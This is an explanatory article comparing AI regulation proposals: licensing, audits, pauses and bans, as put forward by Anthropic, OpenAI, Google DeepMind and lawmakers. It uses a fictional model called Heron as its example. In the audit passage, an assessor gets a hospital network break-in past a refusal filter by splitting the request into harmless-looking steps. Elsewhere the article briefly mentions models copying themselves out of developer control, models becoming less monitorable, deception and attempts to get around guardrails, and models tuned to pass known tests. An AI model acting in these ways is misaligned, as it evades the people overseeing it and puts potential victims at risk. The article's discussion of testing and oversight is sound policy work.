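# What AI companies say about licensing, evidence-based oversight and pauses in development

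## What a licence, an oversight regime and a pause each require

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. A handful of companies build them, including Anthropic (the maker of Claude), OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 the heads of these companies have repeatedly asked governments for regulation, but they have disagreed about what it should contain. Some of their proposals would require a developer to publish its test results, while others would let an official stop a training run. Because both are called regulation, people who follow the news can easily think the companies all want the same thing.

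Little of this is law in the United States. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) described federal legislation as largely stalled, with Democrats due to take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the most demanding state bills failed and that those that passed were modest and close to what the industry already did.

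### Six instruments

These rules differ in four ways: what the developer must do, when it must do it, who can refuse permission, and who has to prove their case in a disagreement. The instruments are listed below from least to most strict.

| Instrument | What the developer must do | When | Who can say no | Who bears the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish safety procedures and test results; report serious incidents | At release and at set intervals | No outsider; an authority can only punish false or missing statements | The authority, which must show a breach |
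| Outside audit | Give an independent assessor access to the model and the records | Usually before release, then periodically | The developer alone, unless the law attaches a consequence to a bad finding | The assessor, who must find the fault |
| Approval before release | Submit the trained model and wait | Between training and release | A public authority | The developer, who must show that the model meets the standard |
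| Approval before training | Submit a plan and a risk assessment, and wait | Before the training run | A public authority | The developer, who must argue for a model that does not exist yet |
| Pause | Halt training above some level | From a set date until a term runs out or conditions hold | The legislature, in advance; whoever judges the conditions can end the halt | Whoever wants to resume, or no one if the term is fixed |
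| Ban | Never build the prohibited system | With no end date | The legislature, which would have to repeal the ban | Whoever wants the repeal |

Licensing, or prior approval, means either of the two approval rules. Evidence-based oversight means disclosure and audit, along with the power to restrict a model when the findings justify it.

### One model under six rules

Suppose a fictional company called Calder wants to train a model called Heron. Training runs from February to the end of June, testing takes up July and August, and Calder plans to start selling Heron on 1 September. In July, testers ask Heron to break into a copy of a hospital's computer network, and it succeeds in one attempt out of five. Calder adds a filter that refuses such requests, tests it, and decides Heron is ready.

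Under a disclosure rule, Calder publishes the one-in-five figure, describes the filter and sells Heron on 1 September. No official has to read the document first, and Calder breaks the rule only if it hides the figure or lies about it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says his company helped to pass laws of this kind in California, New York and Illinois. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he defended them as the right approach for a period when nobody knew what form the risks would take. The idea was that developers would disclose their procedures, tests and critical incidents, and legislators would later use that evidence to write narrower and better rules.

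An audit adds a check by someone outside the company. Calder's assessor splits the request for a break-in into twenty harmless-looking steps, and the filter lets most of them through. Calder now has a bad report, but it can still sell on 1 September unless the law forbids it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out this gap in a plan that OpenAI published in June 2026, under which the evaluator cannot block deployment. The choice of auditor also matters. Anthropic's framework of the same month, as summarised in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, has developers use at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. It also adds a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that a company cannot choose a lenient one. A closer form of audit uses an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access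 close to an employee's.

If release requires approval, Calder cannot sell Heron until an authority agrees, and Calder has to show that the filter works. If the authority needs until December, Calder loses three months of sales even though nobody has shown that Heron is dangerous. Heron already exists during the review, so Calder's engineers can use it and a thief can steal it.

This kind of approval differs from a power to block in what happens while the authority is undecided. A developer that needs a licence must wait, whereas one subject only to a blocking power can go ahead, so Heron would go on sale on 1 September. Amodei compares his plan to the work of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers. But he lists a government power "to block or deter" deployment if, in light of a third party's assessment, a model presents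 unacceptable risks in one of four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Read literally, that puts the burden on the government. The list leaves open whether a developer must wait for a verdict, which determines whether the plan is a licence or strong evidence-based oversight.

A government can also gain a veto without a licensing law. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. Two months later, the advocacy group ARI (2026) claimed that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI campaigns for a federal framework, so it has an interest in making the present arrangement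 look arbitrary. But if the claim is right, developers already need something like approval before release, and Calder would have no published standard to try to meet.

If approval is required before training, Calder has to make its case in January, before there is a Heron to test. It can offer results from smaller models, a forecast, a security plan for its data centre and a promise about what it will do if the tests go badly. This is weaker evidence than a finished model gives. But an early decision also covers the risk that the model causes harm or is stolen while it is still inside the company, which approval before release does not cover.

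Parts of this idea entered the companies' own proposals on 30 November 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for legislation. According to *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026), these include a mandatory risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally. An assessment has little effect unless someone can act on it, and *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei also suggested giving the government authority to block training. Here too, it matters what happens if the government doesn't respond. A power to stop a run that Calder has announced is milder than a duty on Calder to wait for permission, because Calder could go ahead unless it was told to stop.

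A pause would apply to Calder however good its plan is. If a six-month halt begins on 1 February, Heron starts in August at the earliest, and so does every rival model above the line. Models already on sale stay on sale unless the law covers them too. A pause can also last until certain conditions are met, as in the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026. According to the summary in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, advanced development would stop until a new federal agency is running and has rules and review processes in place. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Calder would therefore face a pause and then a licence requirement.

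The same bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, and whether the ban covers Heron depends on how that term is defined. Sanders and Casar define it as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The Los Angeles Times paraphrased "match or exceed" as exceeding human ability. If Heron works about as well as a competent professional in law, programming and accounting, the sponsors' wording arguably prohibits it, while the newspaper's version does not. Calder would then risk severe penalties, which run to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution, for companies.

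### When a licence works as a pause

The order of strictness in the table holds only if the conditions are comparably hard to meet. If the approval authority asked Calder to prove that no user, however skilled, can get past Heron's filter, Calder and its competitors would all fail, because testers can only report the attacks they tried. Frontier releases would then stop even though no legislator had voted for a pause. Conversely, a pause that ends once a company files a security plan would be over in a week for any company that already had one.

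In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under this proposal, the company's most recent, a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before moving past each of a series of capability thresholds, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The criteria for the first threshold would centre on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. But OpenAI also observes that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. If that continues, no developer will pass the first threshold, and the standard will halt progress until the problem is solved. It is unclear whether the standard would bind anyone. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει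 όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI left open how the limits would be enforced and what part governments would play.

Amodei wants what he calls pacing, which means slowing the gains in capability so that safeguards keep up, without halting development. Under one of his measures, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The measure is aimed at recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable models, which is "full" when no human takes part. The wait would stop only one use of one model, though VandeHei and Allen call it a pause. If the wait began when training ended, Calder could not use Heron to develop Heron's successor before late August, but the wait itself would not prevent Calder's human engineers from starting sooner.

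### Deciding which models a rule covers

Hardly anyone proposes applying all these requirements to every chatbot. Under proportionate regulation, duties grow with the risk of the model or the size of the developer. OpenAI's founders gave the usual reason for this in an early statement on superintelligence, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. They said that applying similar standards to technology far below the regulatory threshold would "water down the focus" on the systems that worry them. Legislators can measure three main things to decide where stricter duties begin.

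The easiest measure is training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. A developer can estimate it before training begins, so it suits every instrument, including approval before training. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's framework starts at 10^25 FLOP. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less calculation, so a dangerous model may one day fall well below a threshold that once covered only the leading models. Anthropic expects this, and proposes to review the criteria at least once a year and eventually to move from compute to capability.

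Anthropic's rules apply only to developers that pass the compute line and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test can bring in a rich laboratory that sells nothing yet. These financial thresholds spare small firms the cost of compliance, but they have little to do with how dangerous a model is. If Calder is a young company that earns $20 million and spends $400 million on research, none of the framework's duties apply to Heron, including those that cover hospital break-ins, though they would apply to an identical model from a larger rival.

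A capability threshold is a measured level of ability at which stricter duties begin. Measured capability comes closest to what people fear, but somebody has to build the model before anyone can measure it, and people then have to agree on the measure. OpenAI favours perplexity, in combination with other evaluations. Perplexity records how well a model predicts text, and better predictors score lower. A model that gives the correct next unit of text a probability of one in ten, on (geometric) average, has a perplexity of 10. InfoCom, drawing on reporting by TechCrunch, says OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that values are hard to compare between laboratories and that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The second limitation is a problem for a safety rule, because a model could become much better at breaking into networks while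 its score stayed the same. The scores that OpenAI has published also come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

### Two moratoriums

The press uses "moratorium" for two proposals that have almost nothing in common. One is a pause on AI development. The open letter of 2023, in the words quoted in Sen. Bernie Sanders's office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, asked laboratories to pause for at least six months and, failing that, asked governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". (The title of that press release adds yet another use, for data centres.)

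The other moratorium would have stopped state legislators from regulating AI. In 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives put a ten-year halt on state AI regulation into a budget bill. This was a form of preemption, in which a federal law stops US states from making or enforcing their own rules. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, welcomed the halt in *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation* because it "will give this market time to grow". Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument", as reported in CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, and asked for a federal transparency standard. In November 2026 he also rejected a pause on AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". A headline that Anthropic's chief opposes a moratorium could therefore refer to either position, though the two reflect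 very different views.

### The companies and the dates

Anthropic asks for a statute that would let the government block a release and, since November, a training run. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also want outside testing and common standards. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that all three companies agreed on these in July but disagreed about how much power the federal government should have. Microsoft and xAI have been less specific. According to VandeHei and Allen, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, sees "no path forward without regulation", and Elon Musk of xAI backed the direction of Amodei's September essay. Meta has released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and Nvidia sells the chips on which developers train, so a rule about who may train or hold a model would affect both businesses.

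- **March 2023:** An open letter asks laboratories to pause for at least six months.
- **May 2023:** Altman suggests licensing to a US Senate committee.
- **June 2025:** Amodei opposes the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.
- **2025 to early 2026:** California, New York and Illinois pass disclosure laws.
- **June 2026:** Trump signs the order on voluntary sharing; Anthropic asks for a power to block releases.
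- **12 and 23 September 2026:** Amodei calls for pacing; Sanders and Casar unveil their bill.
- **29 September 2026:** The leading laboratories sign a voluntary accord at the White House.
- **30 November 2026:** Amodei outlines legislation, and OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence.

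## The case for approval before release

### The licence proposals of 2023

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee to make companies like his apply for a licence. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would make, Altman said he would create an agency that licensed "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also wanted safety standards that included tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself out of its developer's control. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would audit the results.

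His written testimony was more cautious, asking the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for the most capable models. The two differ greatly, because a developer that only has to register can carry on without waiting for an answer. At the same hearing, IBM's privacy and trust officer, Christina Montgomery, instead urged Congress to concentrate on the areas where AI could do society the most harm, according to BusinessLIVE's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman calls for rules to guard against AI abuses* (2023).

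Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, made a more detailed proposal for licensing nine days later. In *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, the company proposed licensing both the developers of highly capable models and the operators of the data centres behind those models. A licensed developer would tell the regulator about a large training run in advance, assess the risks, have internal and external experts test the model before release, and accept checkpoints along the way. The data-centre licence would presumably make the developer's licence harder to evade, since an unlicensed developer would struggle to get computing power. Microsoft was itself one of the largest operators of such data centres and could expect to get a licence.

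The fullest argument came in July 2023 in *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues. Most of them worked at universities and research institutes, but some were employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper notes that an author need not agree with all of it, so it does not amount to company policy. *Frontier AI Regulation* identifies three difficulties: dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in use, and models spread through theft, copying or open release. It therefore calls for government and industry to write safety standards, for developers to register and report what they are building, and for somebody to enforce the standards. The means of enforcement it considers include a licence for frontier models and a supervisor with the power to investigate and punish.

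Amodei (2023) testified before the same Senate subcommittee as Altman. He compared the models of the near future to cars and aeroplanes, and asked that new ones pass a series of safety tests, some of them by third parties, before the public could use them. In his June 2026 essay, however, he writes that Anthropic "ultimately" settled on transparency as the right approach for 2023 and 2024. Both accounts can be accurate if the company changed its mind after he testified. His 2026 proposal repeats the aeroplane comparison from his testimony.

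### Why check a model before anyone can use it

The argument for approval before release is that the harm may be permanent, the developer knows more than the regulator, and competition puts careful companies at a disadvantage.

Most product law works after the event, when a court makes a company pay for the harm its product caused. The prospect of paying is supposed to keep the company careful, but this fails when the possible damage exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose Calder, the fictional developer of Heron, is worth $2 billion, and releasing Heron without further testing carries a 1 per cent chance of a cyberattack that does $50 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is 0.01 × $50 billion, or $500 million. No court can collect more than Calder has, so Calder's own expected loss is at most 0.01 × $2 billion, or $20 million. If a three-month review would cost Calder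 $60 million in sales, Calder does better to release at once, even though a review that caught the fault half the time would reduce the expected damage by $250 million. These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on the 1 per cent, which nobody knows how to measure for a real model.

Money also cannot repair some kinds of harm, and a biological weapon is the usual example. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off after an accident but cannot take back what users have already learned from it. An open-weight model is harder to withdraw, because no order will remove every copy from other people's machines. So the power to withdraw a model after release is a poor substitute for checking it beforehand, at least for open-weight models.

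By the time an official hears of Heron, Calder's engineers have worked with it for months. They choose the tests and keep the records. Under a disclosure rule, the authority has to build its case from information that Calder mostly controls. A licensing rule gives Calder a reason to hand that information over, because it needs the authority's approval to release Heron.

The same gap in knowledge can be used against licensing, because an official who understands little about Heron may refuse a safe model or approve a dangerous one. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs, which he calls a "Hayekian point", after the economist Friedrich Hayek. His answer is to have technical testers examine the model and let the official decide based on their findings. This helps only if the testers can learn things the developer has not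 arranged for them to see. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, would let developers help write the tests at first, but he wants the testing body eventually to build "held-out" tests that developers have never seen. Otherwise a developer could tune a model until it passed the known questions, and passing would be weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

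Competition discourages testing because testing takes time and a company that skips it gets to market first. Suppose Calder and one rival each decide whether to spend two extra months on tests. If both test, each earns $90 million. If neither does, accidents and lost trust leave each with $70 million. If only one tests, it earns $40 million and the other earns $120 million. Whatever the rival does, Calder earns more by skipping the tests ($120 million against $90 million, or $70 million against $40 million). The rival faces the same choice, so both skip the tests and earn $70 million instead of $90 million. A rule requiring both to test would make both better off, which is one reason a company might sincerely ask to be regulated.

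In a July 2026 op-ed for the Financial Times, Altman wrote that an outside body could guard against "the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Amodei believes competition can also encourage responsible practices. His November essay describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company that adopts a responsible practice attracts recruits, and rivals copy the practice so as not to lose them. But he does not think this is strong enough to make a law unnecessary, because he argues that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

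The case for approval before release depends on a combination of harm that nobody can undo, evidence that only the developer can supply, and rivals who will not wait. None of these justifies a licence on its own. A legislator worried only about damages could make developers buy insurance, and one worried only about racing could require the same tests of every developer and let them release regardless of the results. The case also depends on a reviewer who is right often enough, and fast enough, to justify the delay.

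### Altman's reversal in 2025

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 to testify before the Commerce Committee. The chairman, Ted Cruz, asked him how adopting a heavy-handed system of prior approval, as Cruz said Europe had, would affect the American position in the race with China. Altman answered that it would be "disastrous".

His reasons at the hearing were mostly about speed. He thought American companies were only slightly ahead of Chinese ones and could lose their lead while waiting for permission. He could not see how OpenAI would comply with fifty different sets of state rules, and he asked for a single, light-touch federal framework. He also said that as he learned more about how the world works, he had become more afraid that regulation could go too far.

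Cruz's comparison was inaccurate. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and, for the most powerful ones, to assess risks and report serious incidents, but no official has to approve such a model before its release. Altman's answer could therefore be read charitably as rejecting only an exaggerated form of licensing, although he did not offer the senators a lighter version of the licensing agency he had proposed two years earlier.

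He also left most of the original argument unchallenged. He did not suggest in 2025 that the harm had become easier to undo or that companies had stopped racing. He gave more weight to the risk of losing the lead to China, which had little place in his 2023 list. By then, a new administration hostile to AI regulation had taken office, and OpenAI had become a much bigger business. It is hard to tell from outside how much each of these factors influenced him.

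In a September 2026 interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman said he had expected Congress to set up a "basic framework" after his 2023 testimony. He attributed its failure to do so to the pace of the technology and the difficulty of regulating the right things without slowing innovation. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because halfway between that testimony and the interview Altman, who had earlier asked for the licensing agency, advised Congress against prior approval.

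### How the idea came back

Claude Mythos Preview revived the case for approval before release in 2026. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit weaknesses in critical software, and limited access to selected partners. Amodei took it as proof that the risks had arrived. In a Bloomberg interview, published by the Los Angeles Times as *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*, Hassabis called it a "warning shot" and said that biological risks might follow in a couple of years.

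The Trump administration did not want a licensing law. Its June 2026 executive order did not go as far as requiring developers to seek approval, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block New* noted. But that month the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic briefly withdrew them, according to SiliconANGLE. OpenAI agreed to offer its GPT-5.6 models first to government-approved partners. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described these episodes as "improvised regulation" by an administration that publicly resisted "an FDA for AI", an equivalent of the agency that approves medicines.

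So the companies could no longer release models freely, even without a licensing requirement. Hassabis told Bloomberg that Google DeepMind was also talking to the government about its new models, and that doing this "in an ad hoc fashion" would not be sustainable. A company in that position has a commercial reason to prefer a formal procedure, even if it doubts the safety argument. That doesn't make the safety argument wrong, but it helps explain why three competitors put forward plans within five weeks.

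### Three designs

Amodei published his proposal, which borrows from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), on 10 June. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a compute threshold for the four risks he lists. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei calls the private version "regulatory markets", because testers would compete for business under public standards. Anthropic's accompanying framework includes the power to delay a release as well as block it, according to Quartz (2026). Amodei wants the blocking power limited to the four risks, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

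Diario TI reports that Amodei's November essay would let regulators block training and internal use as well as release, again where the risk is unacceptable, and would have government agencies or licensed third parties do the testing. In Diario TI's summary, the tests cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The last of these replaces automated research, the fourth item in June, which now has its own principle, the wait of 60 to 90 days. National security is a much looser category, and an official who wanted to hold back a model for political reasons could more easily cite it. Unless the law defines the term, this weakens the protection Amodei asked for in June.

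InfoCom reports that under this plan, developers would remain liable for harm even when they had met the new requirements. This is a concession by a company that would need the approvals. In the United States, federal approval of a high-risk medical device shields its maker from many claims for damages, and AI developers could have asked for similar treatment.

Hassabis published his plan on 14 July and modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain that FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation that oversees American stockbrokers, and that the industry pays for it while the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. The AI body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis wants industry to provide most of the money because the body would need expensive staff and a lot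 of computing power. The body would run tests in areas relevant to national security with federal agencies and the US national laboratories, and it would look for signs of deception and attempts to get around safety guardrails. It might revise the tests about every three months.

Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Fortune (2026) reported this as "at least 30 days", which would make 30 days the minimum time for review instead of the maximum. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the US market. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body working before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

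Altman's op-ed of 1 July is the least detailed of the three. It followed a G7 summit in France where he and other company heads discussed common standards with world leaders. He proposed an international forum under American leadership, made up of government representatives, independent technical experts and others. He modelled it on the rules for aviation safety, international financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. In May 2023, he and two other founders of OpenAI had suggested a body like the IAEA for superintelligence, in a statement included in AI Impacts' (2023) collection of the laboratories' views.

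The forum would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that followed the rules. Countries that accepted the standards would get stable access to the most advanced models, according to ECO's *O plano de Sam Altman para “tornar a IA segura para todos”* (2026). Companies in those countries would need regular certification to keep their access, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Σαμ Άλτμαν* (2026).

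| | Amodei's agency | Hassabis's standards body | Altman's international forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | A government agency, or private testers that the government licenses | The body, with federal agencies and US national laboratories; outside auditors may help | The forum's experts would analyse capabilities and risks; who would test each model is open |
| How long | The June essay sets no period for the tests | Up to 30 days before release | Left open |
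| Who pays | Left open in the June essay | Mostly the industry | Left open |
| Who can block | The government: release in the June plan, and also training and internal use in the November one | Nobody at first; later, a model that failed could not enter the US market | The forum could withhold access from countries and companies that break the rules; its power over a laboratory's own release is unclear |
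| What is exempt | Developers below the compute and financial thresholds in Anthropic's June framework | Any model below the body's benchmark scores | Left open; OpenAI's plan for US law covers only a handful of leading laboratories |

The exemptions differ more than they seem to, because Amodei's plan would exempt a small company that built a very capable model cheaply, while Hassabis's would cover it based on how well the model scores. Hassabis would also include foreign frontier models and open-weight ones. Including open-weight models follows from the argument about permanent harm, since nobody can reverse an open-weight release.

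### Which of these are licences

None of the three men presents his plan as a licence for models, but the word matters less than whether a developer must wait while the authority decides. American merger law has a rule that falls between a licence and a power to block. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually 30 days, and can then go ahead unless the government extends its review or goes to court.

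Hassabis's plan is voluntary at the start, so Calder could ignore it. If Calder submitted Heron on 2 August and the testers found on 22 August that the filter failed, Calder could still sell Heron on 1 September. Once compulsory, the plan would be the clearest licence of the three, because Heron would have to pass the tests before deployment. The 30 days would be a target for the reviewers, and if the tests were unfinished on day 31, Calder could not release Heron unless the law allowed it. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory. Congress would probably have to act, because a private body cannot by itself bar a product from a national market.

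The comparison with FINRA makes Hassabis's proposal look milder than it is. Firms that sell securities to the American public generally have to belong to FINRA, and individual brokers have to pass its examinations, so it acts as a licensing body for firms and people. Hassabis would require similar approval for products, which is closer to what the FAA does.

Amodei's plan is harder to classify because his June essay contains two standards. In one passage he writes that the release of a frontier model should be "blocked or reversed" if the model does not meet "high standards of safety". In the list that follows, the government can act if it determines that the model presents unacceptable risks. If Heron's test results were ambiguous, showing neither that it meets a high standard of safety nor that its risks are unacceptable, Calder could release it under the second standard but not the first.

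The aircraft comparison favours the stricter reading, since the manufacturer has to show the FAA that a new design complies with the rules. The Decoder also read Amodei this way, writing that models "should pass technical inspections before they ship". If a law required the third party to finish its tests before release, Calder would at least have to wait for the tester. Legislators have yet to write whether it would also have to wait for the government, which would make Amodei's plan a licence rather than compulsory testing plus a veto. The November version raises the same choice at the start of training, when a wait would cost a developer more.

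Altman's forum would instead in effect license customers, because its certification would decide which countries and companies may use the most advanced models. The penalty for breaking the rules is loss of access. That is a serious threat to a bank or a government that depends on ChatGPT, but a much weaker one to OpenAI, which would still have its own models. The forum could put pressure on a laboratory by closing foreign markets to it, which is how Axios reads the proposal. But the member countries would have to act together, and SiliconANGLE called enforcement "the open question". Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), a commentary on the standards that company heads had offered at the summit, raises the same concern about enforcement.

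OpenAI's plans for American law do not include approval by a public authority before release. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, asked for mandatory national rules based on capability, including common testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting (Lehane, 2026). He also wanted shared standards for when development should slow or stop. OpenAI's June blueprint gave its assessor no power to block a release. Altman now accepts compulsory tests, a long way from his position of May 2025, but he has not repeated his May 2023 call for an American agency that can refuse a licence.

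OpenAI's proposal of 30 November, which sets out a series of capability thresholds, comes closest to licensing because it puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a licence would. But according to Diario TI, the plan relies on standards that companies agree among themselves. Altman had written in the July op-ed that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

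## The case for disclosure, testing and audit without prior approval

Supporters of evidence-based oversight agree with supporters of licensing that officials know less about a model than its developer does. But they conclude that the law should first make information about models available, and should restrict a model only when findings about that model justify it.

### Uses, sectors and models

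IBM calls its version precision regulation, a term it has used since 2020. Montgomery told the Senate hearing in May 2023 that the government should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Companies would assess the effects of the riskiest uses in advance and tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. A program that screens job applicants would face strict rules and one that recommends films would face few, even if both used the same model.

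Google preferred to rely on existing regulators. In a June 2023 filing to the US Commerce Department, it opposed a single "Department of AI" and suggested that a technical agency, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, should advise the regulators of banks, hospitals and other sectors. A health regulator can probably learn about AI faster than a new AI agency can learn about medicine. Hassabis's 2026 plan for a dedicated testing body departs from this approach, at least for frontier models.

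Neither approach deals well with Heron. A health regulator would oversee a hospital that used Heron to schedule operations, but if a criminal used it to break into the hospital, the police would get involved only afterwards. No sector regulator would be responsible for the ability that Calder's testers found in July.

Anthropic therefore wanted to place narrow duties on model developers. In *The case for targeted regulation*, published in October 2024, it urged governments to act within eighteen months. Targeted regulation meant simple rules that would address catastrophic risks from the most capable models and burden everyone else as little as possible. Developers would publish their safety policies and test results, and the law would give them incentives to make those policies good.

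In June 2025 Amodei asked Congress to require disclosure by law. CNA reported that his proposed standard would require developers of powerful models to adopt testing policies, publish how they planned to reduce national security and other risks, and disclose before release what they had done to make a model safe. He acknowledged that Anthropic already released such information and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar policies. He wanted a law because companies might become less willing to disclose as their models grew more powerful. The proposal would also demand little of Anthropic, since the new duties would mostly fall on rivals that disclosed less.

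### Why begin with light rules

Amodei (2026) made the general argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He argued that a company that voluntarily adopts a safety measure takes the burden on itself, while a government can destroy economic value and coerce people who doubt the risks. He accepted that the doubters may be right. He also argued that regulation often backfires, especially when the technology is changing quickly. He therefore wanted the simplest and least burdensome rules that would do the job, and called transparency legislation "the right place to start" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

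He said that going much further would require stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger and enough understanding of the danger to write rules with a chance of working. Disclosure is meant to help with both.

But legislators who wait for evidence may get it too late. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei calls this the Collingridge dilemma, in which the effects of a technology are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. Disclosure is supposed to ease the dilemma by giving legislators evidence before an accident happens. That works only if tests reveal the danger first and legislators then act quickly, but Amodei complains that AI can change beyond recognition in the years Congress takes to pass a law.

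The light-rules stage was short. By June, Amodei was writing that it was time to "go beyond transparency". He said the evidence was then strong for cyberattacks and that biological and loss-of-control risks might follow, but his June proposal covers all three.

### How an if-then commitment works

Test results are more useful if the developer has decided in advance how to respond to a bad one. An if-then commitment specifies a capability threshold, a test for whether a model has reached it, and a safeguard the developer must put in place if it has. People who disagree about when a dangerous ability will arrive, or whether it will, can still agree on what to do if it does.

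OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. The model could do so by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of software weaknesses that matter in practice. OpenAI checks for this with automated tests and closer studies by experts, and an internal safety group advises the company's leaders on the results. OpenAI commits not to release a model at this level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm.

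At the next level up, "Critical", a model could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Safeguards must then be in place during development as well, and OpenAI has voluntarily committed to halt further development until it has specified adequate ones.

Suppose Calder adopts the same rule. Heron broke into the copy of the hospital network in one attempt in five, and Calder has to decide whether that counts as High. An attacker can usually try again. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 per cent. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a defence that stops one may stop the next for the same reason, but the chance is probably still well above 20 per cent. Calder therefore puts Heron at the High level and adds its filter. It has kept its commitment only if the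 filter works, and the assessor who split the request into twenty steps found that the filter mostly fails.

Calder could also have avoided the problem by setting an easier threshold or using a weaker test, because the developer writes the rule, runs the test and judges the result. OpenAI's framework also allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Such a clause is understandable under competitive pressure, but it makes a company's promise depend partly on its least careful competitor.

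Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends these commitments despite their flaws. He compares them to a minimum viable product, the rough first version that a software company releases to find and fix problems. He argues that companies should try out imperfect commitments now because thorough research into AI risks could easily take decades. He thinks critics should focus less on weak justifications and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the questions they listed as open. He also advises policymakers to encourage constant revision instead of imposing detailed rules or waiting for the field to mature.

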